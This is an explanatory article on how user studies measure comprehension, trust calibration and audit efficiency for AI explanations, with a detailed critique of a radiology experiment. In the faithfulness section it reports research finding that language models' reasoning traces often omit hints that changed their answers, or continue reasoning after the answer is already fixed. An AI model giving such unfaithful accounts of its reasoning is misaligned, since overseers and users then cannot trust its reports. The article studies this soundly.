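# Measuring comprehension, trust calibration and audit efficiency in user studies of AI explanations

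## What the studies are and what they try to measure

User studies of AI explanations are experiments in which people work through cases using an AI system's answers. Some participants also see an explanation, meaning anything presented with the answer to show how or why the system reached it, and the researchers measure what difference the explanation makes. The work belongs to the field of explainable AI (XAI) and borrows most of its methods from psychology and human-computer interaction.

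A radiologist might be shown a liver scan and a language model's diagnosis, based on the same scan and the case notes, of hepatic echinococcosis, a parasitic infection that forms cysts. Below the diagnosis are about 190 words of step-by-step reasoning, the average length in an experiment with 101 radiologists (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). She can accept the diagnosis or write her own.

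The reasoning could change her understanding of the system, if she notices that it relies on the patient's travel history and hardly on the image. It could also change how far she trusts this particular answer and how long she needs to check it. Checking could be quicker if the text points her to the right part of the scan, but she also has 190 more words to read. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists who got only a label such as "pneumothorax" (air around the lung) still had to search the image for it, and saved almost no time. With the model's reasoning and a pre-filled report, they reported large time savings and rated their trust and confidence about half a point higher. These ratings can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

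### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it pushed the system towards its output. The scores appear as a heat map on a scan, as highlighted words in a text, and as a ranked list of details, such as the billing address, for a card payment. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, in their general form change parts of the system's input and record how the output changes, without using its internal workings. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 70.6% reported using feature attribution, but they named 16 different techniques, so a finding about "feature attribution" may apply only to the technique tested.

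Other explanations show cases instead of scores. The radiologist might see three earlier scans that the system treats as similar, along with their confirmed diagnoses. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have produced a different output. For example, the system would have answered "simple cyst" if the lesion had no calcified wall around it.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. Some models write one because the prompt tells them to think step by step. Others learned to write one through reinforcement learning, which rewards traces that lead to a correct answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found that trained traces on mathematics problems ran from hundreds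 to more than a thousand steps per answer, which is more than anyone checking an answer is likely to read.

Finally, a system can write its reasons after the answer exists. The generator may be the same model or a second one trained on human-written justifications. It learns what a good reason sounds like, but nothing ensures that its text reflects the computation behind the answer. When displayed, these reasons can look exactly like a reasoning trace.

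### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which correctly describe how the system reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge assumes are the model's own. If those reasons are convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no reasons at all.

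Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it more closely, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the system. For example, if a heat map marks five words as decisive, the tester deletes them and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness measured by degree, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

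A common test of reasoning traces adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 multiple-choice questions. He kept the cases where the hint changed the answer and checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best.

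Du and colleagues tested how much single steps in a model's trace affect its final answer. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in the trace and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. One geometry solution contained two similarly worded steps expressing doubt about a possible mistake. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone could only partly tell how much each one mattered. It seems unlikely that a hurried human would do much better, though Du and colleagues did not test people. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a related mismatch in nine open-weight models, whose traces often continue reasoning after the answer is already fixed inside the model.

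*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace can be faithful, reflecting exactly what the model relied on, and still be incorrect. That would be a fairly good outcome for the radiologist, because a trace that accurately shows a bad inference gives her a chance to catch it.

### Comprehension, trust calibration and audit efficiency

Comprehension is how well a person can predict what the AI will do and where it will fail. This requires more than understanding the explanation itself. The usual test is forward simulation, in which the person gets an input and predicts the AI's output. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants did well on questions answerable from the explanation and substantially worse on unanswerable ones, where the correct response was that one cannot tell. For example, a heat map shows where on a scan the system found its evidence, but not what the system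 would have answered for an older patient.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the AI and how often it is right, both overall and case by case. Trust here means an attitude or stated belief. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from reliance, which is the act of following the AI's advice. A radiologist who feels 80% sure of every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated overall, but she is as sure of the wrong answers as the right ones, so she can't tell which to reject.

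Audit efficiency is how much correct checking of AI outputs a person achieves for the time or money spent. Measuring it requires both the accuracy of the checking and the time or money it took. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), doctors reported that reading a CT scan and preparing the report took 26.25 minutes on average without AI and 13.13 minutes with it. These figures measure only speed, because the paper leaves diagnostic accuracy to a separate evaluation. The doctors could also copy and edit the AI's draft, so some of the time saved may have come from typing less rather than checking faster.

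One of these quantities can change without the others. In an invented example, a radiologist checks 20 AI diagnoses, 16 right and 4 wrong, and then a comparable set of 20 with written reasoning attached.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 20 cases | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Right diagnoses accepted | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
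| Correct verdicts per hour | 15 | 25.5 |
| Average stated confidence in the AI | 80% | 95% |

Her audit efficiency has risen by 70% if measured as correct verdicts per hour, but has fallen from 3 to 1.5 if measured as errors caught per hour, so the reported result depends on which measure the study uses. Her trust calibration has worsened, because her confidence used to equal the AI's accuracy and is now 15 points above it. She also accepts three wrong diagnoses where she used to accept one. Her comprehension may not have changed.

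Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system whose explanations improve trust calibration but not comprehension. Its heat map highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but everything they have come to believe about which words the system uses is false.

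### What makes a study controlled

In a controlled study, researchers randomly assign participants to see different explanations. If radiologists could choose, those who like new software might pick the written reasoning, and the results would mix the effect of the reasoning with the habits of those who chose it. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, although small groups can still differ by chance.

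The study also needs an arm (one of the groups or conditions it compares) in which people see the same AI answers without the explanation. Otherwise, it can't attribute any effect to the explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier experiment by Lundberg and colleagues for lacking this arm. In that experiment, five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen better with an AI's risk score and its explanation than with neither, but the score alone might have caused the improvement. One of the datasets in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) has a different confound. The radiologists got the AI on their second pass through the same 50 cases, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from the effect of a second look.

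The last requirement is ground truth, the correct answer to each case, which the researchers use to score both the people and the AI. It is often less reliable than the name suggests. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* uses the average probability that five expert radiologists gave to each finding, so an AI that sees something the five missed counts as wrong. Exam answer keys can be wrong too. Young cites an estimate that about 6.7% of the answer labels in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, are wrong.

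### Valid and reliable measures

A reliable measure gives the same result when someone repeats it, or when a second rater scores the same material. For raters the usual statistic is kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If two raters each call 90% of explanations "clear", they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), four people screened papers together until their kappa passed 0.8, before one of them continued alone. Young reports that three automatic methods for scoring the same 10,276 reasoning traces gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9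 percentage points apart, with a kappa as low as 0.06 for one type of hint, so his percentages for the 12 models deserve some caution.

A measure is valid if it captures what it claims to capture, and it can be reliable without being valid. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians to rate several explanation formats. The physicians rated a box drawn on the image together with a written report highest for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet half of them trusted false AI diagnoses, across all the formats. The ratings may well be a sound measure of what physicians like, but they would be a poor way to judge whether a format protects patients.

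The same test can be valid for one claim and useless for another. Forward simulation is a reasonable test of comprehension, but Amarasinghe and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither forward simulation scores nor people's own ratings predicted how well explanations helped them with a real task. So researchers who want to claim that explanations improve decisions have to measure decisions. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) notes that rigorous validation of what questionnaires measure is still relatively rare.

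### Three levels of evaluation, and how few papers involve people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no human participants. The researcher picks a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, and shows that a method scores well on it. This takes little time or money, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

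Human-grounded evaluation gives people, usually lay people, a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what change to the input would produce a different output. In application-grounded evaluation, domain professionals do all or part of their actual job, and the study measures whether they find more errors or make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend that such studies also compare the AI's explanations with ones that a human colleague wrote. Application-grounded evaluation is the most expensive level and the hardest to organise, but it tests the claim that most developers of explanations want to make.

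Results from simplified experiments do not always hold under more realistic conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues had professional fraud analysts review card transactions with the real proportion of fraud, and scored their decisions based on money lost. They found no evidence that explanations helped beyond the model's risk score. An earlier experiment with the same analysts had found a gain from explanations, but half of its cases were fraudulent and it weighted every error equally.

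Most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 matched search terms for human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of the 253 had tested something with people, or 0.7% of the total. That figure is surely too low. Suh and colleagues assessed only the 253, and their search pairs "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "evaluation" and "interview" but not with "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentions a "user study" but uses none of the listed phrases. They argue that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

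Counts that cover a narrower set of papers find a higher share with user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at 617 explanation papers from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024 and found user studies in 11%, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. A language model classified the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 25 of its answers, agreeing with 88% of them. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. For machine-learning conferences, a tenth to a fifth seems a better estimate, and the share is higher at human-computer interaction venues.

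The existing studies are mostly small. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 of them, with 3 to 680 participants each. Of these, 81 had fewer than 100 participants, and only 35 reported using experts in the system's subject. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used novices. Of the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' test, 13 do not report how many people took part.

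## Setting up the comparison: tasks, groups and AI errors

### The task and its ground truth

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) describes an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. They see the flight's details and an 80%-accurate AI's prediction of whether it will be late. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. Participants who also see an explanation follow the AI's wrong predictions more often, and the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

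Hullman and colleagues object that the participants never learn how common delays are. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its warnings are right 80% of the time and it makes sense to heed them. If only one flight in ten is late, in every 100 flights the AI flags 8 of the 10 late ones and 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Only 31% of its warnings are right, and the best choice is to book anyway. A participant who doesn't know the base rate can't work out which choice is better, so the researchers can't conclude from her choice that she reasoned badly. The participants do see a confidence figure for each prediction, but they aren't told whether it describes the AI's accuracy on flights like this one or the chance that this prediction is right.

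Researchers who want to judge people's decisions have to tell participants which answers are possible, how answers will be scored, and enough about base rates to work out the best response. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants the necessary information in at least one arm. The other 29 may still have found real differences between arms, but they can't show that anyone was reasoning badly.

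Establishing ground truth also takes more judgement when the task is realistic. Spitzer and colleagues had radiologists type a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list, and counted only complete answers as correct. "Metabolic toxicity" was marked wrong if the cause was manganese poisoning. Giving credit for partial answers led to similar results. Insulin dosing has no single correct answer, so *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured clinicians' accuracy as agreement with the dose recommended by a panel of three endocrinologists.

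### What each arm isolates

A full study of explanations has four arms: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with its explanation, and the answer with a sham explanation (random, shuffled or irrelevant). Researchers can answer a different question by comparing each pair of arms.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| AI answer alone against no AI | The effect of the advice |
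| AI answer with explanation against no AI | The effect of the advice and explanation together |
| AI answer with explanation against AI answer alone | The effect of adding the explanation, including its length and appearance |
| Sham explanation against AI answer alone | The effect of having any explanation on the screen |
| Real explanation against sham explanation | The effect of the explanation's content |

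The arm that shows only the AI's answer prevents the common mistake of blaming explanations for overreliance that occurs without them. In the pilot study for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants with feature-based explanations followed 62.5% of the AI's wrong recommendations, and participants without any explanation followed 62.0%. Participants who saw predicted outcomes, a different kind of explanation, followed 70.9%. That is about nine points more than the group without explanations, but the difference is only suggestive because the standard deviations across participants were 22 to 26 points.

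Each kind of explanation also needs its own arm. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation with feature importance scores and two kinds of counterfactual, one showing a single changed input and the other a range. Only the range significantly improved both understanding and trust over no explanation. Combining the two counterfactuals in one arm would have hidden the difference between them.

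Some studies add an arm with evidence but no answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present and picked out the words that supported it. One of the five arms let participants explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation, which separates the value of the information from the effect of being told an answer. Another arm combined the recommendation with an explanation and cues about uncertainty. If that arm does better than the recommendation alone, either addition could be the reason.

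The no-AI arm shows whether people do better with the AI than without it. Researchers should also report how well the AI does alone, which requires no extra participants. Spitzer and colleagues found that the language model alone outperformed the radiologists in every arm, including those who read its reasoning. Participants in the no-AI arm also have to work without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned use of AI by the control group among the threats to such trials. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, some control radiologists looked things up online, as they would at work, but none reported using a language model.

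### Sham explanations

People behave differently when they believe an AI is helping them, even if it does nothing. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) describes experiments in which a sham AI system changed people's decisions and physiology, and replicates the bias with 95 people online. According to its title, the effect is robust to negative descriptions of the AI. An explanation could also change behavior by making the system look more competent, whatever the text or heat map contains.

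He and colleagues are among the few to have tested this with clinicians. Their AI recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and its explanation lists the ten factors that most influenced the dose, such as earlier blood glucose readings. Eight clinicians went through 40 cases three times, first without AI, then with the recommended dose, then with the dose and its explanation. The average difference between their doses and the panel's fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89. The overall improvement was significant, but the gain from adding the explanation was not. Average confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

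In a further test on ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that each factor appeared with another factor's contribution. The benefit seen with the real explanations weakened and in places reversed, most of all among the junior clinicians. So the clinicians seem to have been responding to the content of the explanations, not just to the presence of a list.

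There are several reasons to be cautious about this. Ten cases and eight clinicians give at most 80 judgements. The benefit score also mixes dose accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who kept the right dose but felt less sure of it would score lower, even though a nonsensical explanation is a good reason to feel less sure. The shuffled lists were also a poor placebo, because a placebo should look like the real thing, and experts had checked that none of the lists matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. A visibly wrong list may do harm that neutral filler would not.

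He and colleagues had adjusted the method that produced the real explanations until its output agreed better with medical knowledge. The top ten factors included 58.6% of those that experts considered most influential before the adjustment and 80.6% afterwards. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the researchers compared plausible explanations with implausible ones, so the test can't show whether clinicians would do better with a faithful explanation than with an equally plausible unfaithful one.

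One alternative is to show participants the real explanation of a different case, with the same length and layout. This looks more natural, but some of its content may happen to fit the case they are judging, so the sham can still give them relevant information.

### The same people or different people

In a between-subjects design each participant is assigned to one arm, and in a within-subjects design each participant goes through all of them. Each person in a within-subjects study is compared with themselves, so differences in skill cancel out and the study needs far fewer participants. He et al. had only eight clinicians and would have learned very little by dividing them into three groups.

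When participants see more than one kind of explanation, they carry over what they learn from one to the next. Someone who has seen 20 heat maps knows roughly what the AI relies on, and still knows it when the heat maps are gone. For this reason, *CoAX* (2026), in which people predicted an AI's decisions, used a separate group for each kind of explanation. Each person predicted some decisions with the explanation on the screen and others without it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) instead showed every participant both kinds of explanation, so that they could compare them in interviews afterwards.

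The order of conditions can also affect the results. In He and colleagues' study, all the clinicians went through the three steps in the same order, so they had already dosed each patient twice by the time they saw an explanation. At least a week passed between steps, and nobody told them that the cases were repeats. But the average error fell by 0.13 units at the second step and 0.12 at the third, as it also might have if they were simply improving with practice. He and colleagues concede that the fixed order may have had a minor effect. The usual remedy is to divide the cases into sets, rotate the sets so that each appears equally often in each condition, and vary the order of conditions between participants.

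Many studies mix the two designs. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), separate groups worked with no AI, with its answers alone, or with answers and explanations. The group with explanations saw one kind for half the study and another for the rest. Almost all studies show each participant both correct and wrong AI answers, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did. A participant who saw only correct answers could not show that she can spot a wrong one.

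### When the advice appears

Participants can see the AI's answer from the start, or they can answer alone first, then see the AI's answer and revise their own (the two-step procedure). If a radiologist sees the AI's answer, "simple cyst", from the start and gives the same answer, she may have followed the AI or may have known it anyway. With the two-step procedure, researchers can see whether she changed her mind. But answering first may make her less willing to change her answer, so the procedure can alter the behaviour it is meant to measure.

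*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* had participants solve all the cases alone first, then go through them again in random order with the AI. This leaves some time between a person's own answer and the AI's advice, but it also gives everyone a second look at every case.

Most two-step studies reveal the AI's answer and explanation together, so a change of mind could be due to either. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) separated the two. People checking claims about non-disclosure agreements could reveal the model's prediction and make a first guess before seeing the explanation. Any change after that guess could come from the explanation or from the extra time to think.

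For a system already in use, it makes sense to show advice at the same point as in the real workflow. Spitzer and colleagues showed the advice with the case, and cite a trial in which suggestions helped GPs only if the GPs saw them before forming a hypothesis.

### Payment and attention

Suppose an online study pays 5 cents for each correct answer on 20 cases, and the AI is right on 16 of them. A participant who accepts every AI answer without reading it earns 80 cents. She would earn another 20 cents if she caught all four errors and rejected no correct answers. If that takes ten extra minutes, checking pays $1.20 an hour. Participants who overrely on the AI under these terms may only be doing so because checking isn't worth their time.

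*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowdworkers making decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned bonuses, usually for accuracy, and eight didn't mention payment. The schemes varied a lot. One study paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of answers correct. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, that scheme would reward people for accepting all of its answers. Another study paid 5 cents for each correct answer and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one.

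The effect of payment is unclear, and only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how it might have influenced their results. Kaur and colleagues cite one experiment in which rewards affected overreliance and another in which the amount at stake did not affect trust, at least within the small range tested. Hullman and colleagues recommend paying participants by the same scoring rule used to judge them. If researchers care most about missed errors but pay equally for every correct answer, participants are working towards a different goal from the one used in the analysis.

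Spitzer and colleagues paid nothing extra for accuracy because radiologists get no such bonus at work. That makes sense for professionals, but some participants may have tried less hard than they would at the hospital, since a mistake in an online case harms no patient.

Participants may also ignore the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that people would look at every explanation with equal care, but found that they often did not read them in detail. When this happens, comparing study arms measures the effect of displaying an explanation, which may be much smaller than the effect of reading one. Someone deciding whether to add explanations to a product probably wants to know the effect of displaying them. Testing people on the explanation would show who had read it, but a test also makes people read more carefully.

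Researchers can screen out people who don't understand the task, but the results then describe only those who passed the screening. *CoAX* kept 335 participants and excluded 165 who failed what it calls a straightforward comprehension screening. The excluded third would probably have found the explanations hardest to use.

### Whether people could solve the case alone

If participants get 95% of cases right unaided, an explanation can barely improve their accuracy. If the cases are far too hard for them, they can't check the explanation's reasoning and can only judge it by how convincing it sounds. Spitzer and colleagues had three radiologists rate the difficulty of candidate cases from 1 to 5 and left out those that were too easy or too hard. The remaining 20 still ranged from level 1 (eight cases) to level 5 (two cases).

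The no-AI arm gives the average unaided accuracy for each case, which lets researchers separate easy cases from hard ones afterwards. They can't use this average to determine whether a particular radiologist in another arm would have got a particular case right without AI. They need her own answer for that, either from the two-step procedure or from an earlier round without AI.

The evidence participants can look up also affects what a study measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gave participants evidence on each claim to be fact-checked, and they could choose to "do more research" instead of deciding. When the time ran out, the evidence and the explanation disappeared and participants had to decide anyway. Without the evidence, the study would have tested how well people guess whether an AI is right, rather than how well they check it.

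### How often the AI should be wrong

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a participant who works through 20 cases sees only four wrong answers. Her overreliance score can then only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so one lapse of attention changes it by 25 points.

| AI accuracy | Wrong answers in 20 cases | Effect of one more missed error on a person's overreliance | Score for accepting everything |
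|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 50 points | 90% |
| 80% | 4 | 25 points | 80% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 points | 50% |

More participants only partly solve this. An arm of 24 people yields 96 judgements of wrong advice, but if everyone sees the same cases, those judgements cover only four errors. If one of the four is absurd to any trained radiologist, nearly everyone will reject it and the arm will look vigilant. The study needs more different AI errors, which means either more cases or a higher error rate.

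Raising the error rate is cheaper, but people notice. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If people had expected the same success rates to continue, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so they reacted in the right direction but much less than the figures would justify. (They may have expected different success rates when writing their own prompts.)

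Research on rare targets also supports this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. When half were cancerous, they missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. The students were looking for cells rather than AI errors, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a study in which half the AI's answers are wrong will overstate the share of errors people catch when the AI is wrong 10% of the time.

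Practice cases may have a similar effect. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% among the images on which people got feedback, while keeping it at 20% among the images to be labelled. People then missed fewer cancerous cells. By analogy, participants who practise with an AI that is often wrong may be more suspicious of it in the main task, even if it is mostly right there.

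Some researchers show participants more AI errors than they would see in practice, then reweight the results to match the real error rate. Suppose participants handle 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones correctly in a study where half the answers are wrong. For an AI with 80% accuracy, the estimated share of answers handled correctly would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68%. But this assumes people would treat each answer the same way if errors were rarer, which the experiments by Anthis and colleagues and by Epping and colleagues give reason to doubt. It would be safer to run one arm at the real error rate as a check.

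Researchers also have to choose where the AI's errors come from. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* selected cases from a good model's output instead of training a worse model, whose errors and explanations would not be realistic for a system that anyone would use. *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI that rates teaching videos, planted errors by hand. About a quarter of the experts' ratings concerned planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of false positives but only 40% of false negatives, so the overall detection rate depends on the mix of planted errors. Planting errors gives researchers exact control over their number, but they must also invent an explanation for each error, which may be easier or harder to recognize as wrong than one the system would have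 produced.

### The radiology experiment

In late 2025, Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four arms and gave them all the same 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. GPT-4, already an old model, supplied the advice, and the researchers left its mistakes in. The advice took one of three formats. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed five candidates in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third format gave step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

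| Arm | Radiologists | Average length of AI text | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | none | none | none |
| Standard output | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the top answer, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

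The 12.2-point gain over no AI is fairly solid (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), but it combines the effects of the advice and the reasoning. The effect of the explanation alone is the step-by-step arm's advantage over the standard output, which was 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, P = 0.040). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a P value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. Of the two comparisons, only the one with no AI (P = 0.001) meets it.

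A bigger problem is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its text. It got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If those 16 include the same 15, the step-by-step arm had one more case with correct advice, which could add at most 5 points to the radiologists' accuracy. That would not explain the whole 7.2-point difference, but the interval starts at 0.3, so even a small correction would make the result compatible with no effect.

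Spitzer and colleagues tried to address this in two ways. First, they kept only the cases on which the diagnosis and explanation were right in all formats or wrong in all formats. On these, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, but this is weak evidence that it has none. Judging by the percentages, the subset appears to contain only eight cases, and with nearly 90% correct in the standard arm, there was little room for improvement. They also point out that the selection removes cases where the AI's support made a larger difference.

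In a regression on whether each diagnosis was correct, controlling for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step arm still did better than the standard output (coefficient 0.504, P = 0.016) and the differential diagnosis (1.014, P < 0.001). A coefficient of 0.504 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.66, which would raise an accuracy of 80% to about 87%. This is evidence that the explanation had an effect, but the AI made errors on partly different cases in each format, and controlling for correctness doesn't make those cases equally hard.

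Other controls mostly weaken the result. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar characteristics, the advantage of step-by-step explanations over no AI grew to 15.1 points. Their advantage over the standard output was 7.0 points and no longer significant (P = 0.081), and their advantage over the differential diagnosis fell to 3.9 points (P = 0.325). Another analysis controlled for decision time and the length of the AI's text and the radiologists' answers. The advantage then shrank to 4.6 points over no AI and 2.5 points over the standard output. This analysis is hard to interpret because longer text and more time spent on it are part of a step-by-step explanation, so controlling for them may remove some of the effect the study set out to measure.

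In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong AI diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with the standard output. They followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% with the standard output, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when the AI was wrong, but their figures support this only in comparison with the differential diagnosis, where radiologists followed 63% to 80% of wrong top answers.

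Dropout can also make randomly assigned groups less comparable. Of the 156 people who consented, 42 did not finish, 11 failed the attention check and 2 were duplicates. If the long text in the step-by-step arm led some radiologists to quit, those who stayed may have been more patient than those in the other arms.

The experiment therefore shows that receiving GPT-4's step-by-step output instead of no AI produced a gain of about 12 points for US radiologists on these 20 cases. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning and how much from better diagnoses. The researchers could have separated the two by generating the step-by-step output once, then showing one arm only the final diagnosis and another arm the same diagnosis with the reasoning. A further arm with reasoning from a different case would have tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered or just the presence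 of 189 words of text.

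## Measuring comprehension

A radiologist may diagnose more cases correctly with an AI's help and still not know what it would output for the next scan. Researchers therefore have to test her understanding of the system separately. The easiest way is to ask her whether she understands it. For a harder test, they can ask her to predict what it will do.

### Self-rated understanding

Participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation", usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and researchers compare average ratings between arms. This takes seconds and needs no answer key. But people are poor judges of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil reported in 2002 that people lowered their estimates of how well they understood devices and natural phenomena once they had to explain them or use what they knew. They called the initial overestimate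 the illusion of explanatory depth.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who use AI explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The estimates came from a random forest, a model in which 100 decision trees vote, so nobody could follow the calculation by hand. SHAP scores determined the colour of each cell, which was red if the detail in it raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 (they can name the details the AI uses) to 7 (they know how much each value counts and how values interact).

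Near the end of the study, participants took an eight-question test. For six questions, they read a description of an applicant and predicted which of five ranges the AI's estimate would fall into. For the other two, they predicted which of three applicants the AI would rate as the riskiest or the safest.

| When participants rated their understanding | 107 crowdworkers | 40 people with a moderator |
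|---|---|---|
| After studying the AI's estimates alone | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the test, before seeing their score | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their score | 3.64 | 3.73 |

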